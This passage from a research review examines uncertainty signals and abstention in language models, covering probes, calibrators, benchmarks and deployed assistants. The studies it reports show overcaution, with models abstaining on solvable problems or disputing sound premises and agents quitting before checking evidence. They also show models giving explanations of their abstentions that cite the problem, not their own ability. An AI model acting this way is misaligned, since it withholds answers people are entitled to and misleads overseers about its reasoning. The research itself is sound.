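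| Signal | 80 stable errors | 120 varying errors | All 200 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The probe gives some warning of stable errors, whereas semantic entropy gives none. The team keeps both and plans to test a combination on new questions.

Finally, the team tests the probe, without retraining, on a quiz by different writers and on answers based on supplied passages. The AUROC is 0.67 on the new quiz, compared with 0.70 for a probe trained on that quiz. On the passage-based answers, where the labels record whether the text supports the answer, the AUROC is 0.52. The team can use the probe on quiz questions but needs a different signal for answers based on documents.

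## Abstention experiments: what happens when the signal decides

Abstention experiments measure how many answers users will get and how many of those will be wrong, which a team can't work out from an AUROC of 0.70. Researchers use an uncertainty signal to choose which answers a system gives, preferably on questions unlike those used to set the threshold.

### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

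In an early experiment, Kamath, Jia and Liang (*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, 2020) trained BERT, a small language model of the time, to answer questions from SQuAD by picking words out of a passage. Half of each test was new SQuAD questions, and the other half came from one of five other datasets. BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18 to 48% of the questions from the other datasets.

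The simplest confidence score was the probability BERT assigned to its answer. At a probability of 0.6, an answer had about an 80% chance of being right if the question came from SQuAD and a 45% chance if it didn't. A single threshold therefore let through too many answers to unfamiliar questions. On either kind of question alone, the probability worked about as well as the more elaborate method below. It did worse when the two kinds were mixed, because its poor calibration then also made it worse at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right.

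Kamath and colleagues then trained a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. Its inputs were the five highest probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage. Its training data were SQuAD questions plus questions from a third dataset, different from the one in the test. These are the shares of questions that each system could answer at a given accuracy:

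| Signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's probability | 48% | 21% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect signal | 75% | 67% |

Most of the gain came without any unfamiliar training data. When the calibrator couldn't use passage length, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56% to 52%. Passages differ in length between datasets, so the calibrator was probably using length to recognise where a question came from. That helps in this mixture, but might not help with a new source whose passages have a familiar length. The third dataset was most useful when it resembled the test set. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use web snippets, and training the calibrator on either one helped with the other. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts.

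Neither the calibrator nor BERT's probability was much good at finding unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that look like the others but can't be answered from the passage. The researchers had the system declare a question unanswerable when confidence was low, and chose the threshold that gave the best score. The calibrator scored 54.0% and BERT's probability 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for giving every question the same verdict. Detecting unanswerable questions seems to require a different signal from predicting when the model will be wrong.

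### Questions without a proper answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and covers six reasons to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a needed fact, or the user's intent is unclear. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. For maths and science, the researchers copied ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question. Every dataset also contains questions that a model should answer.

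In this test, the models reply to each question, and a small language model judges whether the reply abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise counts as abstaining. The test uses no confidence score or threshold. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main result is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

Training models to write out long reasoning made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 with the models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even on maths and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy further but left abstention unchanged or lower. In a separate series of models, abstention dropped with a training stage that rewarded verifiably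 correct answers. The researchers suspect that this kind of reward teaches models to give definite answers.

The written reasoning often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. A prompt describing when to abstain also raised recall in both kinds of model, with little loss of precision. So some of the failures probably happened after the model had detected signs of a problem, much as in Slobodkin and colleagues' experiments with unanswerable passages.

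Recall is a limited measure here because a model can raise it just by abstaining more often on everything. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing methods at matched coverage. If a trained model answers 70% of questions, one sets the threshold of a confidence score so that it also releases 70%, and then compares the error rates. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that the benchmark has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable, so a model gets no credit for declining an answerable question because it would have gotten it wrong.

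The models in the benchmark, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar effect in the newer GPT 5.4 family, using 6,069 images paired with instructions for a robot. More reasoning effort made the models abstain less, and model size made little difference. Across six models from several companies, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

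### Abstention that depends on the prompt

Models can also abstain on problems they can solve. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three recent commercial models logic problems with the options "True" and "False". Every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The same change had little effect on multiple-choice questions.

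Models abstained nearly as often when the extra option was labelled "Cerulean" or "Triangular" instead of "Unknown", and one model's explanation described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which a model had abstained, the model got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, their explanations cited the problem and not their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases.

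The fall in accuracy overstates the option's harm because it counts each abstention as an error. The models answered about 65% of the problems and got 59% of all problems right, so about 91% of their answers were correct, up from 79% without the option. The averages imply that they withheld roughly 29% of the answers they would have gotten right and 57% of those they would have gotten wrong. Abstention was therefore a real sign of error, but it also lost many correct answers. The 66% also overstates what the models had worked out, since removing "Unknown" reveals that the premises settle the matter.

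Measured uncertainty is similarly sensitive to the answer options in medical questions. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used exam questions in four versions, with or without an option to abstain and with or without the key clinical facts. They measured uncertainty by the number of options on a conformal prediction list. Adding the option to abstain generally lengthened the lists more than removing the facts did.

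Part of this effect may be mechanical. Any probability a model gives to the new option leaves less for the right one, which loosens the cutoff and lengthens the lists. But the human evaluation suggests that the models were also poor at detecting missing facts. Annotators thought abstention was appropriate in 77.6% of the questions with facts removed. The model abstained in only 13.2% of those cases, and 71.4% of its abstentions were appropriate.

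Machcha and colleagues take the 71.4% to mean that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, but abstaining at random would be appropriate 77.6% of the time on these questions. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions in which the model abstained on seven, five of them appropriately. With so few abstentions, the result doesn't show whether the signal is slightly useful or slightly harmful.

A model's stated confidence may reflect how likely it is to answer more than how likely it is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested how well stated confidence predicted abstention and correctness in eight models. On average, its AUROC was 0.16 higher for abstention than for correctness. Calibrated token probabilities showed no such clear gap.

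### Correctness and answerability on the same questions

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether one signal can detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Five models, ranging from 2 to 14 billion parameters, each answered 240 or 300 questions from SelfAware, half of them unanswerable. The models got only 28 to 42% of the answerable questions right. The responses fell into three groups: correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions.

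Wagner trained simple classifiers on two kinds of input. One was answer confidence, consisting of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. The other was the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it answered. Each classifier had to predict either correctness or answerability:

| Input and target (AUROC) | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
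|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence, answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Activations, correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Activations, answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The group averages explain the second row. On a standardised scale, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. It separated correct answers from everything else but did not separate wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The answerability probe's scores averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same groups, so they separated out the unanswerable questions but were similar for correct and wrong answers.

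This also means that the low AUROCs depend on how weak the models were. Suppose confidence ranks correct answers above answers to unanswerable questions 80% of the time, but ranks wrong answers above them only 50% of the time, which is chance. If a model gets 30% of answerable questions right, the AUROC for answerability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.59. If it gets 90% right and those two rates stay the same, the AUROC is 0.77. A stronger model's confidence could therefore look much better at detecting unanswerable questions without containing any new information about them.

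The probes' near-perfect results need even more caution, because the wording of SelfAware's questions is a strong clue to their labels. Wagner's word counter alone had an AUROC of 0.87. When Wagner left wrong answers out of a probe's training data, the probe still grouped them with correct answers. That rules out one possible effect of the labels, but a probe that recognises quiz questions would also group them together.

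The P(IK) question, which asks the model whether it can answer correctly, detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. On another set, which asked Gemma about real and invented countries, ordinary answer confidence reached an AUROC of 0.90 because Gemma was less confident about the invented ones. Confidence therefore fails mainly on flawed questions that a model still answers fluently.

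Further tests compared well-known countries with obscure ones such as Nauru, using matched questions about capitals, languages and currencies. Internal signals detected the obscure countries with AUROCs of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for the output. But the labels counted any answer about an obscure country as an error, even a correct one, so the tests measured something closer to familiarity than answerability.

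### False premises in real questions

To reduce the clues from wording, Wagner turned to CREPE, a set of questions that people asked on the forum Reddit. About a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Each model answered 500 of these and 500 sound ones. The AUROCs for telling them apart were much lower than on SelfAware:

| Signal | Range over five models |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence, untrained | 0.49–0.58 |
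| Answer confidence, trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word counter | 0.59 |
| Trained probe | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.74–0.78 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |

The activations still contained more information than the output or the words, though a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on SelfAware could be expected to score only about 0.7 on CREPE. The SelfAware probes did almost as well on CREPE as probes trained on it. So the two datasets seem to share a modest signal of answerability, while most of the success on SelfAware came from features specific to that dataset.

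Wagner then measured how this affects replies. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never disputed a false premise. When told to point out false assumptions, it disputed 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. For example, it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

A probe can decide which questions get the second prompt. Wagner gave that prompt only to the 35% of questions that the probe rated least sound:

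| Policy | Llama, false premises disputed | Llama, sound premises disputed | Qwen 2.5 7B, false premises disputed | Qwen 2.5 7B, sound premises disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the second prompt | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Use it on a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Use it where the probe suggests | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Wagner reports that the probe roughly triples precision, the share of disputes that are justified. The table shows a smaller gain for Llama, from about 56% to 75%, on equal numbers of false and sound premises. If one in four premises were false, as in CREPE's natural distribution, the same dispute rates would raise precision from 30% to 50%. The probe also missed 58% of the false premises.

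Disputing a premise doesn't guarantee a good correction either. When Llama explicitly disputed a premise, its correction matched CREPE's only 53% of the time in an automatic comparison, which probably missed some valid paraphrases.

### Separate limits on two kinds of error

Wagner also designed an abstention policy with two thresholds. The system answers only if the probe rates the question as answerable and the model's confidence in its answer is high. Under the policy's two error budgets, the system may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and release at most 50% of wrong answers.

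Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the SelfAware data and counted errors on a second part to check the budgets, using an exact binomial upper bound on each error rate. If the system answers none of 41 unanswerable questions, the bound is 7%, because a system with a true rate of 7% would have only a 5% chance of answering none. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of failing, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Wagner used a third part to measure coverage of correct answers, the share of would-be correct answers that the system released.

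All four policies met both budgets with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Policy | Unanswerable questions answered | Wrong answers released | Correct answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0 of 41 | 1 of 18 | 5 of 16 (0.31) |
| Answerability only | 0 of 41 | 2 of 18 | 7 of 16 (0.44) |
| Two thresholds | 0 of 41 | 3 of 18 | 12 of 16 (0.75) |
| Learned combination | 0 of 41 | 3 of 18 | 13 of 16 (0.81) |

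Using both signals clearly helped, since a threshold on confidence alone had to be very strict to exclude the unanswerable questions. But merging both signals into one learned score released just one more correct answer than using a separate threshold for each, so this test doesn't show which method is better. The test sets for the other models had only 8 to 17 correct answers.

The two-threshold policy met both budgets on only two of the five models, while confidence alone and answerability alone each met them on three. The paper's table shows that answerability alone also succeeded with Qwen 2.5 14B, although the paper describes the two-threshold policy as the only one that did.

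Wagner prefers two thresholds because they let a system report the two error rates separately, but the learned combination also had separate bounds on both rates. A better reason may be that two thresholds show why the system withheld an answer. The system could then search for more information when only confidence is low, and question the premise when answerability is low.

A system can meet the guarantee even if only 42% of the answers it releases are correct. Suppose there are 100 answerable questions, of which Llama gets 42 right, and 100 unanswerable ones. At the coverage in the table, the system releases about 32 correct answers, while the budgets allow 29 wrong answers and 15 answers to unanswerable questions. Tighter limits on wrong answers failed on every model, partly because only 18 to 23 wrong answers were available to check them.

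Conformal abstention often has a different guarantee, which is easy to misread. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a system releases a wrong answer to a random question from the error rate among the answers it releases. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those answers wrong has a rate of 5% on the first measure and 50% on the second. The paper also applies a calibrator fitted on TriviaQA to Natural Questions, but claims no guarantee there.

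Wagner's certificates also assume that new questions come from the same source as the old ones. They held up well under that condition. Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits of the data for each of four models. The policy passed the check in 18 to 68 of the splits, depending on the model, and an error rate exceeded its budget on the test part in at most 6% of those cases. On CREPE, a single threshold on the probe limited the share of false-premise questions answered to 15% on four of the five models. It released answers to only 9 to 25% of the sound questions, because the signal's AUROC was about 0.7.

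### Adding a probe to semantic entropy

Using two signals can also help with a single kind of error. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model repeats in every sample. Semantic entropy gives these errors a score of zero, the same as many right answers, so no threshold can bring the error rate below a certain level.

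To separate the tied answers, the researchers trained a probe to predict correctness and combined its output with the entropy using logistic regression. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biology and medical questions. These are the AUROCs on trivia:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
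| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the probe with entropy generally improves on entropy alone. That holds for their simplest entropy score, the average log-probability of the answer, where adding the probe raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. Adding it to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only five. Each test used about 150 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

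The combination may have performed worse because the regression learned its weights from answers the probe had been trained on. The probe looks more reliable on those answers than on new ones, so the regression could give it too much weight. The paper acknowledges a mild bias from this source.

The researchers also tested how closely a system could meet a target error rate. For each target from 5 to 30%, they set a threshold on one set of questions and measured how far the error rate on another set was from the target. With Gemma on trivia, the average gap was 0.215 for semantic entropy alone and 0.057 with the probe added. With Ministral on medical questions, adding the probe increased the gap from 0.196 to 0.532. The medical figures are hard to interpret because the models got only 17 to 23% of those questions right, and because the measure treats a system that answers nothing as though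 it had answered everything.

### Frontier models and deployed systems

Published evidence about frontier models and deployed systems is limited. Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of commercial models, so they mostly count how often the models abstain.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the right answer among the options. When the right answer was included, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 points on average. The increase was largest for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. As a detector of missing answers, abstention would have an average AUROC of about 0.53. A model that doesn't know the answer can reasonably abstain in both cases, but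 the large differences between models suggest that their general willingness to answer affected abstention more than whether the right answer was present.

Agents that analyse satellite images did better at recognising missing evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) included 12 questions without enough evidence and ran each one three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, though Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. Some of the cautious models also abstained often on answerable questions. These are the results on 41 questions that required a map, with the last column calculated from the other two:

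| Model | Abstained | Right when it answered | Right, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 92.4% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66.7% | 85.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% | 72% |

GPT-6 Astra rarely gave a wrong answer, but GPT-6 Sol gave many more correct ones. It is unclear whether Astra abstained on the right questions, because nobody knows how it would have done on the ones it didn't answer. On a larger set of questions that included these, Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models usually abstained after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. They may have abstained too early to establish whether they could answer.

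*EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed assistant that answers merchants' questions at the e-commerce company Shopify. A central model passes each request to a smaller, specialised model. The smaller models used to answer requests they couldn't fulfil, for example by inventing a filter for customers' age and sex. The researchers trained them on about 13,900 real interactions, including 1,086 where the right response was to abstain and give a reason. The possible reasons were an ambiguous request, missing information, an unsupported function, or a request meant for another model.

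In June 2026, the new system ran alongside the existing one on 2,000 real requests. Human experts rated 84% of the new system's sessions as successful, compared with 71.5% for the old system. The smaller models were right 93% of the time when they abstained, and they abstained on 70% of the requests that called for it. These results are encouraging, but the models learned to abstain directly, without a confidence score or threshold. Their training examples also came from the same assistant, so the test provides little evidence about whether a signal would transfer to a new task.

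### Useless thresholds and harmful ones

A threshold can fail by leaving accuracy almost unchanged or by making it worse. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) shows the milder failure in models that extract the names of financial entities from text. On familiar text, answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut the share containing an error from 34% to below 2%. On somewhat different text, abstention cut the share from 59% to between 15% and 25%, but the models answered few sentences. On the least familiar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no signal could be used to pick out a large group without errors.

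With so few right answers to begin with, even if each right answer were three times as likely to pass the threshold as each wrong one, 86% of the released answers would still be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* reports a failure with another cause. When its satellite images changed, the models made some errors with high confidence, so withholding uncertain predictions couldn't remove those errors.

Language models' errors on familiar tasks are also hard to detect among confident answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers with an average probability of at least 95%. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of about 0.51 for finding errors in these answers, which is close to chance. Other signals helped a little. In one model, withholding the least certain fifth of these answers raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%, while a perfect signal would have raised it to 92%.

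Thresholds set on one task sometimes work on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a method that replaces doubtful details in long texts with vaguer statements. Its thresholds, set on one collection of factual texts, kept error rates broadly in line with the targets on another. However, the two tasks were very similar, and the thresholds controlled errors somewhat less well than on the original collection.

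Harmful thresholds are rarer in these experiments. One candidate is Qwen 2.5 3B's own judgment of premises in Wagner's study, which had an AUROC of 0.43. On a test of about 500 questions, chance would rarely give a score that low. A system that refused the questions this model judged unsound would refuse sound questions more often than ones with false premises. The other four models, asked the same question, had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67, so a team that had tested this signal on any of them would have expected it to help.
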